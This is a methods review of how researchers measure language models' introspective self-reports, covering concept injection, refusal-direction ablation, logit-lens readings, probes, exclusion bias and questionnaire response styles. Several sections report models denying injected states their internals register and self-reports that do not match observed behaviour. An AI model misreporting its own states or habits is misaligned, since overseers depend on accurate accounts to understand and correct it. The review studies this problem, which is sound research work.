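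DeTure argues that training has taught models to misreport their own states. As evidence, DeTure points out that models deny having preferences and then choose prompts with recurring themes, such as thresholds, archives and erasure. But a model asked for a prompt has to write something, and its choices can follow a pattern without any state it could inspect and report. DeTure acknowledges having no independent measure of what the models experience. The survey measures how often models deny things but includes no trials in which the experimenter knows that a denial is false.

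### Weakening the habit of denial

In concept injection trials, a model that denies having an injected thought is wrong. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests whether trained refusals contribute to these errors. The researchers removed a direction in the activity of Gemma 3 27B that helps produce refusals. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% of injected trials, and the share in which the model also named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Four other models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, gave similar results.

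Under signal detection theory, the altered model's hit and false-alarm rates give a sensitivity (d') of 1.81. If the original model had the same sensitivity but a stricter threshold, its hit rate of 10.8% would imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The original model may therefore have been able to detect many of the injections but seldom reported them. This calculation assumes that evidence follows two bell curves of equal width and that removing the direction changed only the threshold. Neither assumption is certain.

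Training the models on pairs of replies in which the preferred one affirmed having thoughts also substantially increased detection.

A default "no" hides some detections, but it also makes the remaining "yes" answers informative. The researchers traced Gemma's answers to a group of internal features that promote "no" by default. When an injection occurs, features in earlier layers respond to it and suppress this default, which allows a "yes". The base model lacks this mechanism and claimed detections about as often on sham trials as on injected ones.

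### "Yes" beneath the "no"

An experimenter can also look for a suppressed "yes" without changing the model. The usual tool is the logit lens. A model normally turns only its final layer's activity into token probabilities, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers:

probabilities at a layer = softmax(W × normalised activity at that layer)

Here W is the table of numbers that the model uses to give every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The result is only an estimate of what the model would write if it stopped at that layer, because middle layers may represent information in a form that the final conversion was not made for.

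Lederman and Mahowald used this method on trials in which Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B had received an injection but answered no. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials without an injection. In the last layers, it fell again. (An appendix to the same paper puts the rise at a million to a trillion times, so the size of the effect is unclear.)

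Even a large relative rise in the probability of "yes" can leave the model's answer unchanged if "yes" starts out very unlikely. The rise still matters because it differs between injected and sham trials that produce the same words.

Injection did not raise the odds of "yes" in this way on simple factual questions, but those controls are easy to pass. A stricter test would be to examine the middle layers while the models answer the question about a different model. They showed a readiness to agree on that question, and the suppressed "yes" could come from the same readiness.

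*Latent Introspection* reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers steered the model towards a concept only while it processed the first exchange, whose wording they had fixed in advance. They then stopped steering and asked the model about an injection. The fixed wording prevented steering from adding odd words to the model's earlier reply that could reveal it, and steering was off while the model processed the question. Any effect therefore had to come from the stored results of processing the first exchange.

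The injection raised the probability of "yes" at the output only from 0.2% to 0.3%, so a hundred replies sampled in each condition would probably all have been denials. Inside the model, the difference between the two conditions appeared at about layer 48 of 64, peaked around layers 58 to 62, and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model's earlier activity remains available to it and included a summary of Lindsey's findings. With the document, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. This might seem to show that the model only needed permission to answer truthfully, but the other results don't fit that explanation well:

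- Llama 3.3 70B became less accurate with the document. Its average accuracy over injected and control trials fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.
- Qwen's accuracy reached 84% when the question asked only whether a concept seemed "particularly salient" and the document was meaningless filler.
- In another version, a poetic text about attention raised "yes" to 47% without an injection, and injecting a concept lowered it.

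Uncertainty may also explain part of the hidden "yes", since injection shifted answers to confusing control questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points.

*Latent Introspection* offers three possible reasons for the drop in the final layers, none of which the researchers tested. Post-training may have penalised claims to unusual abilities. Pre-training text may contain few AI systems that can detect such things, making "yes" an unlikely continuation. Or the model may fall back on "no" on unfamiliar questions. The effect of removing Gemma's refusal direction favours the first reason, but that result comes from a different model.

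### A constant answer with varying confidence

A signal can also reach the model's output without changing its answer. Ferrara's eight small models failed to tell altered trials from shams, but Ferrara also asked each model how confident it was in its yes-or-no answer. Qwen2.5-7B reported no change in all 94 altered and 96 sham trials with a usable reply, yet its average confidence was 0.858 on the shams and 0.620 on the altered trials. Confidence alone distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723).

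This model's answer never varies, so it is pure boilerplate by the measures in the earlier sections. But an experimenter who discarded both the answer and the number attached to it would have lost the only self-report in the study that carried clear information about the interventions.

The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It is the largest of eight results, one for each model, and Ferrara did not correct for testing all eight. The interval was also calculated as if every reply were independent, but the roughly 96 trials in each condition used 24 test questions, four times each. If the four replies to each question were nearly identical, the correct interval would be about twice as wide and would just reach 0.5.

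An alteration might lower the model's confidence in all its answers, not just its answer about its own processing. To check this, an experimenter could ask on the same trials how confident the model is in an unrelated fact. If that confidence falls equally, the drop is a general effect of the alteration.

Ferrara also tested whether the models' activity contained the information that their answers lacked. For this, Ferrara trained linear probes, which multiply each number in a model's activity by a learned weight and add up the results:

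score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h values are the activity, the w values are the weights, and b is a constant. A positive score means "altered" and a negative one "not altered". After training on 144 examples, the probe identified the condition correctly in 95.8% of 48 new examples for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% for Mistral-7B, compared with 50% by chance. Probes retrained 200 times with shuffled labels never matched either result. Probes on the activity several layers later made no errors on the 48 examples in either model, so the information had not weakened on its way to the output.

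### Asking for a number

Ferrara's confidence result might suggest replacing worded questions with rating scales. A number leaves no room for "As an AI, I don't have feelings", and it can vary slightly when a sentence would stay the same. But in *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, and found that scales have problems of their own.

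They generated 100 conversations of ten turns with each of eight open models, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each state they built a probe by comparing the model's activity when it was told to act, for instance, happy or sad. At every turn, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it could not affect later turns. Instead of sampling one digit, they calculated the average the model would give:

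rating = Σ d × P(d)

where P(d) is the probability of the digit d. This picks up small changes that a single sampled digit would hide.

The ratings had little to do with the model's state before the question. Even where the two were clearly related, the probe reading from the previous reply explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings. A reading taken after the question, just as the model began to answer, explained 13.6%. Over the ten turns, the models' ratings of their wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe readings for the same states fell.

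Asking for a rating seems to change what the rating is supposed to measure. The probe reading after a rating question differed from the reading at the same point in an ordinary turn by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply moved the reading just as far, so mentioning feelings was not the cause. The reading after a rating question may also partly represent the number the model is about to write, which would make it agree with the rating for a trivial reason.

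The ratings depend on internal activity, since steering a model along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But they are only weakly specific to the state being rated. A rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when picking one of the four probes at random would give 8. On average, ratings were more closely related to their own state's probe than chance would predict, but usually not by enough to make it the closest match. Ratings of the model's own state were also related to its ratings of the user's state almost as closely as to its ratings of "the assistant".

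Larger models did no better at matching the state before the question. But all the models were fairly small, and Martorell and Bianchi ran them in compressed form and used one wording per state. The probes may also measure the emotion a reply expresses rather than a separate internal state. These results don't directly undermine Ferrara's comparison, because Ferrara set the altered and sham conditions and asked the same question in both. A rating that varies from turn to turn is hard to interpret without known conditions like these.

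### From available information to self-monitoring

A blood test can detect high blood sugar in a patient who feels nothing. Similarly, a probe can read information from a model's activity that the model never uses to monitor itself. Unlike the model, the probe is also trained on labelled examples of altered and unaltered activity. Because the experimenter has changed the activity, it would be surprising if no classifier could find a difference.

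In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state into a model, which changed its behaviour. They could still decode the state where the model formed its answer, and with training the model learned to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state at the same rate as in the control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Information can thus be available in a model, and even affect its behaviour, without appearing in its spontaneous reports.

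The contents of an injection can be readable in the same way. In another test in *Latent Introspection*, the model had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Its internal scores revealed up to 1.66 bits of information about the right choice, depending on the prompt, where perfect identification would be log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Yet with the most revealing prompt, the model's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance at showing whether an injection had occurred. Lederman and Mahowald object that such readings show only that the effects of steering last, not that the model recognises them. *Latent Introspection* accepts this limit and does not claim that the model monitors itself in the stronger sense.

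Lindsey requires the model to recognize its state internally before putting it into words. A higher probability of the word "love" is not enough if the model is only being pushed to say "love". But recognition need not lead to words, and Lindsey notes that some animals may introspect without language. A model may therefore be monitoring itself even when it gives a denial, though a readable signal is not enough to establish this.

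Researchers can also change the suspected signal and see whether the answer changes too. Zou and colleagues did this with attention heads, the components that carry information from one token's position to another. In each of three models, they selected 32 heads, about 3% to 4% of the total, and replaced their outputs with those they would have had without an injection. The models then answered "none" more often, even though an injection was present. Giving selected heads their outputs from an injected trial led the models to report a change when there was none. These heads therefore help determine the report, which a probe alone can't show. The experiment still doesn't establish that the heads represent the model's own state as such, which is what Singh and colleagues ask for.

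Ferrara proposes a different test to distinguish a model that reads its own state from one whose altered state merely pushes it towards certain words. The experimenter weakens the intervention until it has almost no effect on the model's other output. If the model still reports the intervention more often than it does on sham trials, it is less likely that the intervention is just pushing it towards those words. Ferrara could not apply the test to the eight models because their reports showed no real advantage to begin with.

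Suppose a model denies noticing anything on all 200 trials of an experiment, but its probability of "yes" is 0.4% on sham trials and 1.2% on injected ones. The experimenter should record 200 denials and a hit rate of zero, and report the difference in probability separately. The experimenter should then repeat the injections and ask the model whether a second model notices anything, using a prompt of the same length. If the probability of "yes" also triples for this question, the injection is probably making the model more agreeable. If it stays at 0.4%, the denials are hiding a response specific to the question about the model itself, and it is worth testing whether that response affects anything the model does.

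## How excluding boilerplate changes an experiment's result

Deleting stock replies and analysing only the rest can create a difference between conditions that is absent from the full data.

### How an exclusion creates an effect

In a hypothetical experiment with 100 injected trials and 100 sham trials, the model reports an event 20 times in each condition, and none of those reports is boilerplate.

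| | Injected | Sham |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of an event | 20 | 20 |
| Boilerplate | 60 | 20 |
| Other replies, with no report | 20 | 60 |
| Report rate, all trials | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Report rate without boilerplate | 20 of 40 (50%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |

Over all trials, the injection makes no difference to the report rate. With boilerplate replies excluded, the model seems twice as likely to report an event when there is one. The injection replaced 40 ordinary replies with boilerplate but produced no extra reports, so the exclusion made a change in wording look like an ability to detect injections.

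The experimenter chooses which trials get an injection, so trials with and without one should otherwise be alike. Deleting replies afterwards can undo this, because the injection affects which trials remain. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) gives the example of a civics class that makes pupils more interested in politics. Suppose a researcher compares only the pupils whose interest is still low. Those who took the class and stayed uninterested are the hardest to interest, while the comparison group still includes pupils whose interest the class would have raised. The class may then seem to reduce voting, even if it has no effect on voting.

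The error can reverse a result. Montgomery and colleagues told some of their 1,182 participants that Donald Trump had named a certain judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. On average, this news lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. Among participants who afterwards placed the judge's politics close to their own, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points, because the news had changed who was in this group. The practice is common. Of 75 political science experiments published in three leading journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 selected or adjusted data using something that the treatment could have changed.

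Excluding boilerplate can bias the comparison even when each condition loses the same number of replies. An injection might produce boilerplate mainly on difficult questions, while sham trials produce it mainly on easy ones. The remaining injection replies would then answer easier questions, on average, than the remaining sham replies.

### Unreadable replies in one study

Ferrara had to decide how to treat unreadable replies because some models did not give their answers in the required format. Across three models, the scoring program could not read 11.1% of replies on sham trials and 14.4% on altered ones. The main analysis dropped a pair of trials if either reply was unreadable. A second analysis kept every reply and counted the unreadable ones as reporting no change.

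In the largest comparison, with 11,216 complete pairs, this choice moved d' from +0.004 to −0.122. Ferrara treats neither figure as evidence about detection, because the second mostly reflects the extra unreadable replies on altered trials.

The effect on each model depended partly on its usual answer. Mistral-7B lost 6.7 percentage points more of its altered trials than of its shams, and its d' fell by 0.250. It nearly always reports a change, so counting a lost reply as "no" lowers the rate at which it does so. Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.7 points more of its altered trials than of its shams, but its d' hardly moved. It nearly always answers "no" anyway, so counting lost replies as "no" changes its rate very little.

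Keeping every reply can also create a false effect. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave so few readable answers that only 10 complete pairs remained. Counting all its unreadable replies as "no" gave a d' of 0.83. This apparently good detection came almost entirely from a difference in how often the program could read the replies.

### Choosing and reporting exclusions

The experimenter should therefore report the result with and without the exclusions, along with how many replies each condition lost and why. In the table for the invented experiment, any reader would notice the 60 and the 20.

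Researchers should set the exclusion rule, like the coding rule, before they collect the main data, especially since alternatives are easy to try. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that researchers can quickly test many prompts, settings and ways of reading replies on a language model, whereas the cost of human participants limits how much they can explore.

Exclusions are safer when they are based on information from before the treatment. Montgomery and colleagues advise researchers to check participants' attention before assigning them to conditions. An experimenter testing a model can run every question without an injection, drop the questions that usually draw boilerplate, and use the rest in both conditions. Zou and colleagues similarly removed strongly biased answer labels before their experiment began.

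How an experimenter should treat an excluded reply depends on whether it answers the question. "I don't detect any injected thought" is boilerplate, but the experimenter can still count it as a "no". If all 80 stock replies in the invented experiment are denials of this kind and are counted this way, both rates are 20%. A garbled reply, or one that stops after "That's a fascinating question", leaves the answer unknown.

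### Bounds for unknown answers

If the answers are unknown, the experimenter can calculate the most extreme results they allow:

lowest rate = reports / trials

highest rate = (reports + unknown answers) / trials

In the invented experiment, the injected rate lies between 20% and 80%, and the sham rate between 20% and 40%. The difference could therefore be anywhere from −20 percentage points (20 − 40) to +60 points (80 − 20). The data are consistent with anything from a harmful effect to a very large benefit, although the analysis without boilerplate seemed to show a clear gain of 25 points.

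This range is 80 points wide, the sum of the two exclusion rates (60 + 20). If each condition had lost only 5% of its replies, the range would be 10 points wide. The bounds do not include random error, which widens the range further.

Narrower bounds need an extra assumption. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that 32 people dropped out of the debunking conversations in its first experiment, compared with 3 and 0 in the two control conditions. It uses a method that Lee proposed in 2009, which trims the group that lost fewer people until both groups have kept the same share. The method removes the highest scores to get one bound and the lowest scores to get the other.

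For the invented experiment, Lee's method assumes that an injection can turn an ordinary reply into boilerplate but never the reverse. The injected condition kept 40 replies and the sham condition kept 80, so the experimenter removes 40 sham replies. If none of those 40 contains a report, the sham rate becomes 20 out of 40, or 50%. If they include all 20 reports, the sham rate becomes 0%. The injected rate is 50%, so the effect is between 0 and +50 points. This range includes no effect, and it applies only to trials that would not produce boilerplate in either condition.

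*Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) compares several remedies on data from a real experiment, in which researchers emailed election officials under different names to ask about voting. The officials answered 70.5% of emails sent under non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those sent under Latino names. The researchers also wanted to know whether the answers were equally friendly, but they could rate friendliness only when an official replied.

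| Analysis | Effect of a Latino name on friendliness |
|---|---|
| Use only the answers received | −3.5 points |
| Count no answer as unfriendly | −6.1 points |
| Use matched pairs in which both officials answered | −5.6 points |
| Bounds for officials who would always answer | −66 to +65 points |

Only the second and third analyses gave an effect distinguishable from zero, and they measure different things. Counting silence as unfriendly measures how often a sender gets a friendly answer, while the matched pairs measure how friendly officials are when they do answer. The matched-pair analysis also assumes that both officials would still have answered if the names had been swapped, which nobody can check.

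That assumption is easier to test with a language model. At temperature zero, the same question should get the same reply each time, so the experimenter can see both outcomes by running it with and without the injection. Ferrara's complete pairs come close to this. The comparison is fair for questions that get a readable answer in both conditions, but it may not hold for the others.

### Why 200 replies may be worth 12

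Keeping the boilerplate can lead to a different mistake, treating each copy of a sentence as new evidence. If a prompt nearly always gets the same reply, the twentieth copy adds little to the first. The within-prompt correlation, ρ (rho), measures how much more alike replies to one prompt are than replies to different prompts. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if the prompt completely determines the outcome.

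The design effect converts this correlation into a loss of information:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of replies = total number of replies / design effect

where m is the number of replies per prompt. With 10 prompts, 20 replies to each and a ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.8 = 16.2. The 200 replies then carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. For a report rate of 20%, the margin of error grows from about 5.5 percentage points to 22.

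More replies to the same ten prompts would hardly help, because the information from one prompt can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.25 independent replies. More prompts would help a great deal. These are three ways to collect 200 replies when ρ is 0.8:

| Prompts | Replies to each | Design effect | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 16.2 | 12 |
| 50 | 4 | 3.4 | 59 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 |

Measured correlations vary widely. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies when models mention individual people, ρ was 0.258, so 2,400 replies were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, reports a ρ of 0.171, which made its 8,830 replies equivalent to about 1,716. Its published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow, though the main effects kept the same direction.

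Repeated ratings of the same item are more alike. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 on one set of items. Ten ratings were therefore worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, so asking one judge the same question ten times adds little. These correlations also suggest that a ρ of 0.8 is realistic for repeated judgements and for replies that are mostly boilerplate, but high for more varied text.

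The correction also depends on what the experimenter wants to know. *From Prompts to Constructs* notes that repeated replies to one prompt may be independent samples of how the model answers that prompt, though they are not like answers from different people. Twenty replies can therefore give a good estimate of how the model answers one question, but they provide little evidence of how it would answer others.

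The design effect can correct in the wrong direction. When each prompt appears in both conditions, differences between prompts cancel out, and *Who Gets Named* warns that the usual correction would then understate the precision. It is better to subtract the sham rate from the injected rate for each prompt and treat the differences as the data. This follows Miller's advice, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), to base the margin of error on the average for each question. Ten prompts give ten differences, and *GYROval* cautions that common corrections for grouped data produce intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer than about 50 groups.

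### Putting a limit on the effect

An experimenter who counts the evidence correctly may find no clear difference between conditions, but that alone doesn't show that the injection had no effect. The invented experiment gave 20% in both conditions, but a true difference of up to 9 points in either direction would remain plausible even if all its trials were independent.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The experimenter first chooses a margin, δ (delta), which is the smallest difference that would matter. The experimenter then tests two hypotheses, that the true difference is +δ or more and that it is −δ or less. If both are rejected, the difference is probably between the two limits. The invented experiment would pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5.

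Ferrara's OWMI study had the opposite problem, because with 11,216 pairs even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The 95% interval for d' (0.0017 to 0.0062) excluded zero, so someone using an ordinary significance test would have concluded that the models could detect the changes.

Instead of choosing a margin, Ferrara calculated the smallest one that the data could support:

smallest margin = (AUROC − 0.5) + z × standard error

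Here z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. The models' advantage over guessing was about 0.07 percentage points and the standard error was about 0.02, so the smallest margin is a little over 0.10 points. At a much stricter level (p < 0.0001), Ferrara puts the advantage below 0.15 points.

This limit accounts for random error but not for the choice of exclusions. It applies to pairs with two readable replies, and the analysis that kept pairs with unreadable replies gave a very different d'. An experimenter should run the equivalence test with and without pairs that have unreadable replies, and claim a limit only if it holds both times.

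### Screening careless answers

Survey researchers have long had to deal with respondents who click through without reading. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) describes a typical check, a question about favourite colours that tells people to select red and green whatever they prefer. Researchers often drop respondents who fail it.

Such checks are imperfect. In one survey with four checks, 69% to 81% of people passed each one, but results on any two correlated at only 0.41 to 0.47. Inattentive people can pass by luck, and attentive people can fail by misreading the instruction. Nakamura and Imai warn that keeping only those who pass can bias the result in either direction. They instead estimate the effect among attentive people using at least three checks with independent errors, without deciding which people were attentive.

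A boilerplate filter is also an imperfect check. Excluding a model's stock denials is only partly like excluding careless people's answers, because a person who hasn't read the question gives an answer unrelated to it, while a stock denial may be correct, as it is on every sham trial.

### Response styles in questionnaires

Researchers also give models questionnaires, usually asking them to rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5. Some models tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which psychologists call acquiescence. A model that answers 4 to both "I am often nervous" and "I am usually calm" may be doing this.

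Reversed items help to catch a model that picks 4 for every statement. The experimenter words some statements in the opposite direction and scores them as 6 minus the answer, so a 4 on an ordinary item stays a 4, a 4 on a reversed item becomes a 2, and the two average to the neutral score of 3. Repeated items show whether a model answers the same statement differently each time, in which case a single answer means little. Repetition doesn't catch boilerplate, because a model that always picks 4 is consistent.

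The usual measure of a scale's consistency, Cronbach's alpha, has the same weakness. Its standardized form is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between them. With 24 items and an average correlation of only 0.3, alpha is 0.91, which looks excellent. If all the items point the same way, a habit of agreeing can produce that correlation by itself.

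*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) measured this habit in 206 open models. Its questionnaire had 24 items on distress, loss of control and personal flaws, and 24 on warmth, absorption and meaning, plus two pairs of opposites and two repeated items. Scores on the two scales had a correlation of 0.36, which fell to 0.03 after the researchers controlled for agreement with both halves of the opposite pairs. Response style therefore accounted for nearly all of the apparent link between the scales, though the four items in those pairs measure it only roughly. The repeated items had correlations of just 0.25 and 0.49 with their first versions.

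The researchers also asked models to answer as a typical person. In an earlier round with 41 models, the quarter with the lowest distress scores rated their agreement with distress items at 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 when answering as themselves, and at 0.47 when answering as a person. The highest quarter gave 0.54 as themselves and 0.58 as a person. The low scorers were therefore able to agree more strongly with these items, but did not when answering as themselves. This could be a trained habit of denial, but a model with no distress to report would also answer this way if it were accurate.

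Plisiecki and colleagues did not score 23 models because each gave fewer than 18 valid answers on one of the scales. These were mostly post-trained models that often refused to answer. Base models could not refuse, since the software allowed them only the numbers on the scale. The researchers therefore checked whether the exclusion rule had produced one of their main findings, that larger models had lower distress scores after post-training but not before. Lowering the threshold from 18 valid answers to 6 barely changed the estimate (from −0.098 to −0.103).

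### When self-reports do not match behaviour

A questionnaire can be consistent and still fail to predict what a model does. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gave 25 models 300 items about habits such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers, 30 times each. Contreras planned to exclude any model that refused more than 40% of the items, but every model refused less than 0.1%. The analysis gave each model the same total weight as a single participant, so that repeated answers wouldn't count as new evidence.

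The answers formed five scales, all with an alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five traits. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and people's ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The correlation was −0.14 for caution, the trait that people rated most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less cautious than the average model, but people rated it as far more cautious.

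Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also had little relation to the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

The gap may partly reflect the format, since rating scales and open conversations are very different tasks. The models' answers to rating items and to multiple-choice scenarios about the same traits were also unrelated. But people and AI judges agreed fairly well about the models' behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.51, so the low figure for self-reports is not just due to poor ratings. The result also fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models predict their own habits badly. Both findings concern general habits rather than current processing.

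### What to report

Each item in this checklist protects one of four kinds of validity. Internal validity means the treatment caused the difference. Construct validity means the measure captures what the experimenter says it does. Statistical conclusion validity means the analysis supports the claim, and external validity means the result applies beyond the cases tested.

| Report | Validity protected |
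|---|---|
| The coding and exclusion rules, and when the experimenter fixed them | Statistical conclusion |
| Counts of reports on injected and sham trials | Internal |
| Exclusions by condition and reason, with results for all replies, for the remaining replies, and as bounds | Internal |
| The judge's error rates, checked by people who could not see the condition | Construct |
| The number of prompts and replies per prompt, with a margin of error that allows for repetition | Statistical conclusion |
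| For a result near zero, the largest effect that the data still allow | Statistical conclusion |
| The score of an outside observer, and whether the model's behaviour changed with its report | Construct |
| The model version, settings, chat template and every prompt wording, with results for each wording | External |
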